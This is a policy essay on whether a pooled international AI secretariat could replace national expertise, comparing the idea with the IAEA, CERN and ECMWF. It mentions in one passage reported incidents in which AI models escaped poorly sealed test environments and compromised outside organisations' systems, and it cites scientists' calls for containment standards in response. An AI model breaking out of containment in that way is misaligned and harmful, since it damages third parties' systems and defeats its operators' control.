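# International technical staff as a substitute for national AI expertise

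## What an international technical secretariat is and why one is proposed for AI

An international technical secretariat is a permanent staff of scientists, engineers and other specialists who work for an international organisation rather than for any one member state. The best-known one belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also employs its own technical staff. In 2026 more than twenty political leaders, some 400 scientists and the head of an AI company called for an international body to deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

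Few governments employ many people who understand AI systems. An international body might spare each government from having to find its own experts. Its members would jointly pay for one group, the pooled staff, and all of them would use its work. Whether this could succeed depends partly on what a secretariat does and who else might do it.

### Who decides and who drafts

States usually create an international organisation by treaty, and they stay in charge of it. They meet in an assembly or conference of all members, and often leave the more frequent decisions to a smaller board. Both bodies are made up of national delegates, who vote as their governments instruct. Delegates change, and many have other work, so the organisation also has a permanent staff, called the secretariat, which prepares the papers they debate and carries out their decisions.

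The secretariat formally decides very little. But whoever writes the first draft of a technical text determines much of what people later argue about, so it matters who employs the drafters.

A rule might require that, before a developer (a company that trains frontier AI systems) releases a new AI system, an independent party test whether it can break into computer networks without human help. This rule is nearly useless until someone specifies which networks to use, how many attempts to allow, how much time to give each, whether the testers get a version with the safeguards switched off, and what success rate is too high. These details are easy to get wrong in ways that a diplomat would not notice. For example, a test that allows ten minutes per network may find nothing where a test of ten hours would find a great deal.

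Suppose first that the delegates write the rule themselves. Most of the drafting would then be done by delegates who have experts at home to help them. The United Kingdom can send someone from its AI Security Institute, a national AI institute (a government body that tests advanced AI systems), with a proposed threshold and test results to support it. A small state without such an institute might send a diplomat who also covers telecommunications and postal treaties. He can object that the rule is expensive or intrudes on sovereignty, but he can't judge whether the threshold is in the right place, so he may vote for the rule without knowing what it does.

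The draft could come instead from international civil servants, who work for an international organisation and may take instructions only from it. Article 100 of the UN Charter bars UN staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, and commits member states not to try to influence them. Specialists in the secretariat would write the test rule, try it out on a few systems, and submit the text to the delegates, who could still amend or reject it. A small state would benefit because the draft would no longer come from another government, but its delegate would still have to trust the secretariat's choice of threshold.

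Secretariats can also borrow staff. A secondee is someone whom a government, institute or company lends to the secretariat for a time while remaining her employer. A cost-free expert works in a secretariat at a member state's expense. A person can be both if a state lends her and also pays for her. A borrowed expert could write the test rule inside the secretariat, but would probably go home in a year or two. A secondee from a developer may know better than anyone how these systems behave under test, but she would be writing the rules for testing her own employer's systems. The state that pays for a cost-free expert also chooses which expertise to offer. If three rich states offer specialists in network break-ins and nobody offers one in African languages, the secretariat will gain expertise in break-ins but not in those languages.

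Outside scientists on a panel are less involved in the drafting. They keep their university posts and meet occasionally to assess evidence. The UN has a 40-member panel of this kind for AI, whose appointment Guterres announced in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*. Such a panel could report on whether break-in tests predict what a system does after release, but someone else would have to turn the report into numbers and procedures.

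Of these people, only the international civil servants are pooled staff in the strict sense, because only they are employed by the body and paid by all its members. In a proposal, "international expertise" may refer to any of the others, and readers can easily miss the difference.

### Why governments are short of experts

People learn to test frontier AI largely by working on it, and most of that work happens inside a few companies. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said in November that models may come from a couple of places while the risk can travel anywhere, and that many countries lack the capacity even to test systems built by others (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). AI capabilities also advance faster than "regulators can staff up", according to Chesterman and Hall's *We can’t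 wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall both took part in the UN's earlier advisory body on AI.

There are fewer figures on the shortage of national AI expertise than complaints about it. Gill cited one from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. This is a loose proxy, because such teams deal with many kinds of security breach and a government may have one without employing anybody who has tested a frontier AI system. Still, a state without such a team is unlikely to have AI testers. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026).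 That figure measures participation and is weak evidence about skills, though it seems unlikely that many of the 111 had a group of experts at home.

### The calls of 2026

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said, "We expect the world may need something like the IAEA," according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*. He wanted the body to be able to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances". These remarks concern coordination and speed and don't mention staff, though the comparison implies some, because inspectors are central to the IAEA's work.

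In the *Financial Times* of 2 July he asked for less, proposing a "simple framework" that Chesterman and Hall describe as a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others. It is unclear from their description whether the forum would employ the experts or only invite them, which is most of what matters to a government with no experts of its own. Chesterman and Hall objected instead to the absence of the UN, and argued for a full international agency that would, among other tasks, help governments build regulatory capacity.

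The call with the most governments behind it came on 21 September from Jonas Gahr Støre, Prime Minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, President of Finland. Twenty-two leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Anews reported that Støre, like Altman, compared the institution to the IAEA. The signatories came close to discussing staff when they asked companies to give "qualified evaluators" enough access to assess risks, and when they asked governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They did not say whose evaluators these would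 be or mention staff for the institution.

By 20 November the signatories had grown to 32 states and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Their absence is a problem for any plan to pool experts, since the United States and China have most of the leading developers and Britain has one of the strongest national AI institutes. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* says the US administration rejects new international governance bodies for AI but may be open to voluntary cooperation.

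On 13 October about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They were responding to a series of incidents in which AI models had escaped badly sealed test environments and compromised outside organisations' systems. They asked for an international body with a narrower job than the one Støre and Stubb had in mind. It would standardise good practice for alignment and for containment (keeping a system from acting outside the space its operators allow), and it would record and track containment failures, which organisations would have to report. The signatories, who came from 34 countries according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026), wanted governments and a wide range of experts to be consulted when the body is set up. They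 did not mention staff, yet somebody would have to read each report and judge whether it is complete, since developers have reasons to leave things out.

The last of these calls came from Guterres on 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. He asked member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted by Arab News. The elements that allAfrica lists include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every country put the measures into practice, but not staff to do the evaluating. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for almost all of that year.

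Political appeals seldom cover staffing, and a leader who wants 30 signatures has good reason to leave it out, so the omission should not be given too much weight. But it does mean that a government can endorse every one of these appeals and still oppose pooled staff. National AI institutes that agreed to share their results could in principle do nearly everything the callers asked for, with a small secretariat to handle logistics.

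The Bridgetown summit agreed on very little that binds anyone. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. The hosts issued a "Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity", which Berliner Zeitung, in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, called a political appeal without firm financial commitments, adding that it was still open who would endorse it. Guterres has proposed a fund for building AI capacity, with a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges, but the declaration names no donors. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that countries in a region share graphics processors, the chips that AI systems run on, but Xinhua reported no similar proposal to share people with the expertise to use them.

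### The claim under test

Supporters of an international body often imply a stronger claim than they spell out, which is that a state without frontier AI experts could rely on pooled staff instead of its own. This claim depends on three premises.

1. **Central work.** One staff can do, once and for everybody, the work for which each government would otherwise need experts.
2. **Recruitment.** An international body can hire people who are good enough for that work, and keep them.
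3. **Use.** A state with no experts of its own can use the results, and can find out when they are wrong.

A central staff could plausibly run the break-in test for many countries. A system that can get into a bank's network in Oslo can probably get into a similar one in Nairobi, so twenty governments running the same test would learn little more than one. Other tests give results that don't carry over well between countries. The UN's scientific panel, in a brief summarised by allAfrica, stressed the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, because the models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Gill made a related point to the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg, saying that risk also arises far from the frontier, wherever people deploy AI without understanding the local context. A staff in one city is not well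 placed to supply that understanding. It also needs access from the developers, which its expertise cannot secure if they or their home governments refuse.

The recruitment premise is perhaps the easiest of the three to overlook. Developers also want to hire the people who can write a good break-in test. A body with an excellent mandate could still fail to recruit them because of its pay scale, nationality rules or slow visas. It could then borrow secondees and cost-free experts from the states, institutes and companies that already have such people, but its pooled staff would depend on the national expertise they were supposed to replace.

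The use premise requires more of a small state than it may seem to. If the secretariat reported that a new system had broken into three of ten test networks, a ministry in Barbados would have to decide whether local banks could use it. Mia Mottley, the country's Prime Minister, said at the summit that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency. Someone in her government would have to know when to use the switch, with the secretariat's report and perhaps an hour to decide.

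Detecting an error in the report is harder still, although it need not take the same skills as writing the report. The ministry could ask another country's national AI institute to repeat the test, or ask outside scientists to review the method. Both options rely on experts from other countries, and the ministry must know enough to suspect an error in the first place. Gill seems to expect states to have some capacity of their own. He told reporters that countries can use the proposed framework "to build up their own national AI safety infrastructure".

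How far pooled staff can replace national expertise therefore depends on how much expertise a state still needs at home to use their work. If two or three trained officials can read the secretariat's results and ask the right questions about them, pooled staff could replace most of the expertise that a small government would otherwise have to hire. If using the results requires a working national AI institute, pooled staff would replace little of that expertise, and states that already had experts would benefit most.

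## How the IAEA divides technical work between its own staff and national experts

Altman and Støre both compared the body they had in mind to the IAEA, so it is the obvious precedent to examine first. The IAEA employs its own nuclear specialists but also uses the work of many others who remain employed by national regulators and laboratories. Two of its tasks show how this division works: writing safety standards, which is much like drafting a test rule for AI systems, and inspecting nuclear material, which is much like running the test.

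### The size of the staff

On 1 June 2025 the IAEA's Secretariat had 1,335 regular posts for professionals, a category that includes inspectors, engineers, lawyers and managers. According to the Director General's report to member states, *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), 1,136 of these posts were filled and 199 were vacant. Two years earlier, 144 had been vacant. Over those two years, 249 people left and 175 joined.

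The Secretariat says the extra vacancies arose because a tight budget made it delay hiring for a number of posts. Each professional vacancy drew 142 applications on average. That is weak evidence that an AI body could fill its posts, because a post can attract 142 applicants of whom none has the rare skill it needs. The Secretariat directs some of its publicity at specialists in areas where it finds recruitment hard. Its Department of Safeguards, which runs the inspections, launched a programme in 2024 to find more candidates for junior technical posts, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The department will need them because 30 of its professionals reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027.

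The figure of 1,335 posts excludes support staff, people on temporary contracts, and everyone paid from outside the regular budget, which member states finance through compulsory contributions. On the same date the IAEA also had 280 consultants, up from 248 two years before. They are not staff, and each works for a limited time on a defined task. Over the two years member states paid for 57 junior professional officers, who are near the start of their careers. The report has no figure for cost-free experts.

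*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €324.1 million goes to salaries and benefits. That would be about €285,000 for each of the 1,136 professionals, so a good part presumably goes to support staff, whom that count excludes. Consultants and outside experts cost €4.8 million, or about €17,000 for each of the 280 consultants, which suggests that most of them work for the IAEA for weeks or months rather than all year.

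The Secretariat had asked for a budget that kept up with inflation, but the members agreed to freeze it in cash terms. This cut €51 million from the two-year proposal, although the IAEA had gained 20 members in a decade and its workload was growing. Much of the planned work therefore has no regular funding. For 2026 the gap is €187.6 million, which the Secretariat can close only with voluntary contributions. The programme that helps states protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage is an extreme case. It has €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs another €43 million. Donors can choose what they pay for, so the members who give most have more say over this work than the voting rules give them.

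### Making one safety standard

IAEA safety standards explain how to protect people and the environment from radiation. The highest levels contain principles and requirements, and the guides below them describe good practice in meeting the requirements. One of these guides, which the IAEA issued in 2010, explains how a national regulator should license nuclear installations. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) proposed a full revision of the guide in March 2022.

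The revision has to pass through the steps in the table below. The minimum times come from the IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), a manual for the Secretariat. The *IAEA Safety Standards overview* (2025), a slide deck, outlines the same sequence, so the procedure has probably not changed much since 2020.

| Step | What happens | Who supplies the knowledge | Minimum time |
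|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A staff member writes a proposal and colleagues review it | Secretariat | 1.5 months |
| 3–4 | Review committees and then the Commission on Safety Standards decide on the proposal | National experts | 5.5 months |
| 5 | Drafting | Secretariat and outside experts | 2 to 12 months |
| 6 | Internal review of the draft | Secretariat | 1 month |
| 7 | First review by the committees | National experts | 3 months |
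| 8 | Member states comment | Governments and the national bodies they consult | 5 to 7 months |
| 9–10 | Staff revise the draft in answer to the comments and review it again | Secretariat, with an expert meeting if necessary | 3 months |
| 11 | Second review by the committees | National experts | 2 months |
| 12 | Editing, and endorsement by the Commission | Secretariat editors and the Commission's members | 4 months |
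| 13 | The Board of Governors approves the text (principles and requirements only) | National delegates | 3.5 months |
| 14 | Publication | Secretariat | 1 month |

One staff member, the technical officer, takes the document through the whole procedure. Miguel Santini was the technical officer for the licensing guide. His proposal had to go to six committees. Five deal with safety (installations, radiation, transport, waste and emergencies) and the sixth with nuclear security. Committee members represent member states, and at this stage they decide whether the new text is needed and what it should cover.

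In step 5 the technical officer chooses outside experts to help with the drafting, some of them suggested by committee members, and the department's directors approve the choice. The officer calls the experts to one or more meetings and prepares the text. The procedure does not specify how much of the knowledge comes from the officer and how much from the experts. An officer who has licensed reactors might need the experts mainly to catch mistakes, while one who has not might do little more than assemble their contributions.

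Governments then usually have 120 days to comment. The IAEA expects each government to consult its national stakeholders, which would include the regulator and nuclear plant operators, and to send one combined set of comments. A government with no nuclear experts has hardly anyone to consult and may send nothing. It still gets a guide that experts from other countries have read several times, which it could not have arranged alone.

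The technical officer enters every comment in a table and records how he dealt with it. He lists the comments in the order of the text rather than by country, perhaps only for convenience, but this also makes it a little harder to read the table as a contest between states. The committees check the table in step 11, when they are not supposed to raise new points. This procedure gives the Secretariat real influence over the wording. Another staff member, the standards specialist, can also rewrite or delete statements "likely to have adverse political, financial or other consequences for the IAEA". But the committees or the Commission can send the document back, or end the project, at five different points.

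The minimum times add up to between 28 and 40 months for a guide. Principles and requirements also need the Board's approval, which adds three and a half months. The lower total assumes that drafting takes two months, which the manual expects of a short addition to an existing text. The licensing guide took longer. Governments had until 25 May 2025 to comment on the draft, according to WNTI's *Drafts Safety Standards posted for official comment by Member States*, a notice from an industry body to its members. That deadline came 38 months after the proposal, compared with a minimum of 18 to 30 months for the same steps, and at least ten months of work remained. A new guide on how regulators should learn from their own experience moved faster, going from the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2023) to the end of the comment period in less than two years.

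If work on an international standard for the network break-in test began in January 2027, this procedure would produce a published text in May 2029 at the earliest. A larger staff would not speed it up much, because committees and governments hold the proposal or the draft for at least 15 of the 28 months. Part of that time is notice, since a draft must be on the committee's website two months before the meeting. Cutting the notice periods would save time, but a national expert who also runs a regulator may need the notice.

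The Commission on Safety Standards is aware of the problem. In the IAEA's *Long term plan for the safety standards*, it asks for an evaluation of the procedure and suggests using other publications, such as Safety Reports, for new technologies. An AI body would probably have to work mainly with these lighter texts. They would lack some of the authority that a full standard gets from its reviews, and a government that had not helped write them would have to rely more on the staff who had.

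### Inspecting nuclear material

States that have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies the declarations and looks for signs of undeclared activity. The IAEA reported that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,150 field verification activities at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. On this basis it drew conclusions about 175 states.

A state's own authority first accounts for and controls the nuclear material in the country. IAEA inspectors then compare what is at a plant with what the state has declared, so inspections suffer when the national accounts are poor. The IAEA acknowledges that the effectiveness of its safeguards depends "to a large extent" on such national and regional systems.

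A group of IAEA staff in Vienna evaluates each state. For many states, the group works out every route by which the state could acquire material for a nuclear weapon and estimates how long each would take. Routes that would take two years or less count as near-term, and the IAEA checks shorter routes more often and more intensively. To make these estimates, the Secretariat needed a model of a secret nuclear plant, with standard times for processing enough material for a weapon and a list of the equipment and knowledge required. Experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped build the model. The Secretariat could hardly have learned from the open literature how long such a plant takes to build and run, and the people who know are likely to come from countries that have built one.

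Inspectors then visit the sites, where they measure the material, check the seals and cameras that guard it between visits, and collect samples. New inspectors take a six-month course of ten modules, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025. They also have to practise in real nuclear facilities. In that year, 34 of the department's 78 training sessions took place outside Vienna, mainly at facilities in member states. The IAEA says such courses rely heavily on the places and people those states provide. A comparable AI body would need somewhere for new testers to practise on frontier AI systems, and the developers own nearly all of them.

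The IAEA has about 55,600 pieces of inspection equipment and other assets, which cost it more than €259 million. Member states develop or test much of what it uses. One example is a floating robot that checks spent fuel in storage pools by the faint glow the fuel gives off in water. The Swedish and Finnish support programmes helped test it at several nuclear facilities, and Australia's programme developed vision software so that it can work with less human help. The United States supplied a system that measures the uranium in cylinders at enrichment plants, and Germany supplied software for a handheld radiation detector.

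The IAEA sends samples to its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to one of 26 laboratories in a network that covers 13 states and the European Commission. Some samples are of nuclear material, which the laboratories compare with the state's accounts. Others are dust wiped from surfaces, in which a few particles of uranium can reveal undeclared work. The IAEA regularly runs comparison exercises across the network to check the quality of the results. It needs staff who can judge the analyses, but far fewer than it would need to do them all itself.

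Most of the help with safeguards comes through member state support programmes. The first dates from 1977, and 24 are now active, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. Twenty-three states and the European Commission run them. In the year to June 2025, they worked on 281 tasks in 28 technical areas. More than 60 of the programmes' active tasks concern training.

According to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, safeguards staff write a proposal for each task, and a coordination team sends it to the support programmes. If a programme accepts, the IAEA and the state each appoint someone to oversee the task. The two sides carry out the plan together, and the IAEA's officer reports on the results at the end. The Secretariat decides what to ask for, but each state decides whether to help. The IAEA tells interested states that a programme brings "no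 annual commitments", which must make it easier to join but also makes it easy to leave.

The total value of all this help is hard to estimate. The part of the verification programme without regular funding grew from €45.7 million in 2018–2019 to €69.1 million in 2022–2023. In the IAEA's programme for 2026–2027 it is about €75 million before capital investment, although the documents may not count it in quite the same way. These sums leave out much of what states provide in kind, such as new equipment, access to nuclear facilities and the time of outside experts. The Department of Safeguards says it cannot easily tally these contributions but regards them as essential.

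States can also help by placing cost-free experts and junior professional officers in the IAEA Secretariat. The IAEA says this benefits the state too, by developing its own competence. These people return home knowing how the inspectorate works. The arrangement is good for both sides, but it is open mainly to states that already have an expert to lend.

The Secretariat makes the final judgement itself. A national laboratory may have analysed the decisive sample, but it does not help decide what the sample means for the country concerned. A group of Department of Safeguards staff evaluates each state, and inter-departmental committees regularly review its reports. The Secretariat then reports its conclusions for the year to the Board of Governors, which "took note" of them in June 2025.

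### Whether the Secretariat replaces national expertise

Arguably, the IAEA Secretariat mainly organises other people's expertise. Without national experts, there would be no committees to review its standards, new inspectors would have few places to practise, and the staff at Seibersdorf would have to do the work of 26 more laboratories. Nearly a quarter of the resources the IAEA considers necessary for safeguards implementation in 2026 are outside its regular budget. The IAEA also builds its members' expertise. In the year to June 2025, it trained more than 358 people from 147 states on safeguards, which suggests that its own staff could not do the job for them.

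The IAEA's standards also leave safety decisions to national experts. Its proposal for the guide on regulatory experience starts from the principle that "regulating safety is a national responsibility". A country that adopts the licensing guide still has to employ people who can assess a reactor design and refuse a licence. The guide gives them a procedure, but they have to judge whether a particular reactor is safe.

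For states without nuclear laboratories, the IAEA Secretariat replaces national expertise in detecting secret uranium enrichment, or more exactly, it supplies expertise that most members never had. The IAEA had 180 members in June 2025, and 157 of them had no support programme of their own, though those in the European Union contribute through the European Commission. Most of the 157 probably could not find out for themselves whether a distant country was enriching uranium in secret. The Secretariat gives them an answer every year, and they can use it without having anyone at home who can analyse a dust sample. Before there was an inspectorate, a government in this position could only choose whether to believe what the great powers told it.

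These states have some protection against mistakes by the staff. The laboratory network includes laboratories in the United States, Russia and China, whose governments would be quick to object to any Secretariat conclusion that their own specialists thought was wrong and that hurt their interests. A small state can learn something from whether they object. This protection is far from perfect, since a great power may also object to a correct conclusion. It requires very little from the small state, but it exists only because several rival countries have kept their own experts.

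On balance, the Secretariat organises national expertise much more than it replaces it. It does replace the ability to judge what other countries are doing, but even there it depends on some two dozen contributors. This is moderately encouraging for AI. A government that wants to know whether a system built abroad can break into computer networks is much like one assessing a foreign enrichment plant, and it could use an answer from pooled staff. When the same government decides whether its banks may use the system, it is more like a regulator licensing a reactor, and it needs its own experts.

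The comparison with the IAEA is weaker when it comes to the supply of experts. The United States, China, Britain and France all run support programmes for the IAEA and have laboratories in its network. None of the four had signed the call by Støre and Stubb at its launch. Developers also hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, and they have no duty to lend anyone their staff or systems. An AI secretariat that started without those four countries or the developers' cooperation would need far more expertise of its own than the IAEA's secretariat has ever needed.

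## How CERN and the European weather centre divide work with national scientists

People who want an international AI laboratory tend to cite CERN, whose 25 member states share a set of particle accelerators near Geneva, including the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They less often mention the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which computes weather forecasts for 35 states. CERN gives scientists a machine to work with, whereas ECMWF employs its own scientists and sends out the results. This difference matters a great deal to a government with few experts.

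### Who works at CERN

At the end of 2025 CERN had 2,575 full-time-equivalent staff on its own budget, 1,235 fellows and graduates, and 12,639 users, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). Fellows and graduates are mostly early in their careers and stay for a few years. Users are visiting scientists who remain employed by their home universities and institutes. CERN has nearly five users for each member of staff, but the difference in hours worked there is smaller because many users spend only part of the year at CERN.

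CERN's *Personnel Statistics 2019* (2020) sorts employees by the kind of work they do:

| Kind of work | Staff | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Research physics | 83 | 107 |
| Other science and engineering | 1,196 | 504 |
| Technical work | 864 | 116 |
| Manual work | 54 | 0 |
| Professional administration | 186 | 34 |
| Office and administrative work | 277 | 9 |
| **Total** | **2,660** | **770** |

Only about one CERN staff member in 32 was a research physicist. Nearly half the staff worked in the beams, engineering and technology departments, which build and run the accelerators, and another 220 worked in computing. Even the theory department, which needs no accelerator, had only 22 staff and 38 fellows, compared with about 500 visiting scientists. These figures are old, but the staff has grown by less than 2% since then, so its make-up has probably not changed much.

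The figure of 83 somewhat understates how much physics employees do, because many people in the second row of the table trained as physicists, and CERN says its staff also help to prepare and operate the experiments and analyse the data. But users do most of this work. They make up about 94% of CMS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments at the LHC, according to *Status of Women at CERN* (2025), a set of slides by WIT, an informal network of women at the laboratory. Similarly, the experiments had 3,677 doctoral students at the end of 2025, while CERN's own doctoral programme had 258.

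### From a proposal to a paper

The history of the CMS detector shows how CERN and national scientists work together. In 1992 physicists, most of them from universities and national laboratories, sent CERN a letter of intent for the detector, which they wanted to put in a collider that did not exist yet. A full technical proposal followed in 1994.

A committee made up largely of outside scientists reviews such proposals for CERN. National funding agencies then decide whether to pay for their own institutes' share of the detector, so CERN's approval achieves little without their money. The process still works this way for ALICE and LHCb, two other LHC experiments that have been planning major upgrades. After the committee had reviewed the plans and the experiments had talked to the funding agencies, both experiments turned to what CERN calls "intermediate" versions.

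Once CMS had approval and money, its institutes built many of the detector's parts at home and shipped them to CERN. CERN's staff built the collider and its surrounding infrastructure, and contributed to the detector much as another large institute would.

CERN's operators accelerate the protons and make them collide inside the CMS detector. Work on the LHC machine took the equivalent of 294 full-time staff in 2025. Members of the CMS collaboration run the detector, and they recorded 91% of the collisions that year. The data go to a network of computing centres in many countries, so a doctoral student in Helsinki can search the data for a rare particle without moving to Geneva. She writes up the analysis with colleagues, and other members of CMS check it before the collaboration submits the paper to a journal.

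The CMS experiment submitted 84 papers in 2025. Its best-known paper announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, twenty years after the experiment's letter of intent. That paper has nearly 3,000 authors, most of whom did not work for CERN.

Newer experiments divide the work in much the same way. SHiP will look for particles that interact only very weakly with ordinary matter. Its 42 institutes in 18 countries are working on the technical design, while CERN prepares the area where its proton beam will hit a target. The collaboration hopes to start recording data in 2032.

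### Whether CERN spares its members their own experts

No CERN member has to build a large collider for itself or find the engineers to run one. The common description of CERN as a pool of scientists that spares each country from employing its own is therefore right about accelerators. Even here, CERN gets help from national laboratories such as TRIUMF in Canada, which tested a prototype of a device that will tilt the LHC's beams to produce more collisions.

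The main benefit of CERN goes to member states that already employ physicists who can use its collider, and the more of them a state has, the more it gets. A member state with no physicists would still get some benefits, such as contracts for its companies, jobs for its engineers and places for its students, but nobody at home could study the collisions it was paying for.

At CERN, expertise may count for more than membership. In 2019, 35% of its users were nationals of countries that were neither members nor associate members. A good physicist from a country that pays nothing can usually work there if an institute that takes part in one of the experiments employs her, although CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in 2024.

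I think the best argument for CERN as a model is that it creates national expertise. Fellows and doctoral students leave after a few years, and some go home and start research groups. A country that joins with five physicists might have 50 in a generation, and it will not have missed much, since experiments also take a generation. The same process would be too slow for frontier AI because the systems change within months.

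An AI body modelled on CERN would own powerful computers, have access to frontier AI, and invite researchers to bring their own tests. A researcher from Nairobi could come for three months to test how well a system's safeguards work in Swahili. This would be very useful to Kenya, but somebody in Kenya would first have to train and employ her. Otherwise, no Kenyan would use the facility, even though it was open to them.

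### What ECMWF does for national weather services

ECMWF comes closer to what supporters of pooled staff have in mind. Florence Rabier, its Director-General until the end of 2025, described its role in *50 years of ECMWF* as solving the hardest research problems in medium-range forecasting, which no single country could tackle alone. The medium range extends to about two weeks ahead. A forecast for Ireland that far ahead depends on the weather over the whole globe, so every country needs the same global calculation.

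The centre has 23 member states and 12 co-operating states. It had 578 staff in 2025, with 305 in Reading, 222 in Bonn and 51 in Bologna, according to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some of them work on climate and air-quality services for the European Union, so fewer than 578 produce and improve the weather forecasts.

Each day ECMWF collects about 800 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ground stations and other sources. Its physics-based model uses about 60 million of them to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, then calculates how it will develop. Small errors in the starting point grow quickly, so the centre also runs the model many times from slightly different starting points. If most of these runs show a storm reaching Denmark on Friday, the forecast is fairly reliable, whereas if only a few do, the storm is possible but unlikely.

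All this requires a supercomputer that can do 30 million billion calculations per second. Member states may use a quarter of it for their own work. They also get the centre's forecasts, and ECMWF's *Financial statements of account 2024* treats providing these as its key duty to them. A small country therefore gets a global forecast without employing anyone who could build a global model, and in this respect ECMWF's staff do replace national experts.

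National weather services still run observing networks, calculate more detailed forecasts for their own territory, and warn the public. ECMWF can tell the Croatian service that heavy rain is likely on Friday, but the service has to know which valleys flood and when people should leave. In 2025 the centre's courses on forecasting and computing had 1,967 attendees from its member and co-operating states. These states evidently think they need trained people to use the forecasts well.

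The largest members, the United Kingdom, Germany and France, also run their own global models, so ECMWF has not led them to give up this expertise. Smaller states benefit from being able to compare the models, as they do from the nuclear laboratories that check the IAEA's work. If the British and German models both give a different forecast from ECMWF's, a forecaster in Zagreb can see this and be more careful.

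A weather service can also check ECMWF's forecasts against the weather that follows. After a few hundred forecasts, one competent statistician can work out how often ECMWF is right. The result of the network break-in test can't be checked this way. If pooled staff reported that an AI system could not break into a bank's network, the report might look correct for a year simply because nobody had seriously tried. A ministry would find it much harder to learn how far to trust pooled staff than a weather service does with ECMWF. This is a serious weakness in the comparison, and it concerns the third premise of the case for pooled staff, that a state without experts can tell when the results are wrong.

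### How ECMWF built its own AI system

Since February 2025 ECMWF has also produced daily forecasts with machine learning. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) was trained on weather data going back to 1979 to predict how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and it forecasts the coming days without solving the equations of physics. That July ECMWF added a version that makes 51 forecasts at a time to show the range of possible outcomes.

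ECMWF found that AIFS's medium-range errors were typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of its physics-based model for most quantities. It also says that AIFS can make a forecast with up to 1,000 times less energy. The centre made these measurements itself, although a committee that advises its member states' Council reviews forecast performance every year. ECMWF still needs the physics-based model, because AIFS takes its starting conditions from it and the AIFS ensemble has a coarser grid, at 31 kilometres compared with 9.

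The team behind AIFS seems to have been small. ECMWF's annual report does not give its size, but the 2024 paper that introduced the system had 16 authors, including the Director-General. That count is at best a rough guide, because some of the 16 probably did little of the programming, and many other people had spent decades building the archive used to train the system.

National services helped too. AIFS runs on Anemoi, software for machine-learning weather models that ECMWF develops with many of its members. According to ECMWF, Latvia, Morocco and Slovenia recently joined the project, bringing the number of participating services to 17. A participating service can adapt the software to its own region if it has somebody who understands it. So even a project that began with a small central team has given national services a reason to hire machine-learning specialists.

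The technology companies Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind all presented machine-learning weather models in 2022 and 2023, before ECMWF had one in daily operation. They trained these models largely on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces and anyone may use for free. The companies had more machine-learning engineers and computing power than ECMWF, but they needed its data.

They also need people with much the same skills as the AIFS team, so they very likely compete with ECMWF for staff. The annual report does not mention this as a problem. ECMWF's total staff grew by about 49 between the end of 2024 and the 2025 count, but this is weak evidence about machine learning staff, because a centre can grow overall while losing a few specialists who are hard to replace.

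ECMWF's experience is encouraging for pooled AI staff, up to a point. It is a public body with a small team, and it caught up with some of the world's richest companies within about two years. But it had advantages that a new AI safety body would lack. It already had the archive, the starting conditions for each day's forecast and users who trusted it. Weather models are also tiny compared with frontier AI systems, so the centre could train one itself.

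### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

A "CERN for AI" can mean a laboratory that hires researchers or a facility that visiting researchers use. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, clearly meant a facility when she compared the European Union's planned AI gigafactories to CERN. Scientists and companies from across Europe would use these very large computing centres to develop large models. This is fairly close to how CERN works, except that companies are among the users. Such a facility would help a country whose researchers lack computing power, but it would not give a ministry anyone to explain whether a model is dangerous.

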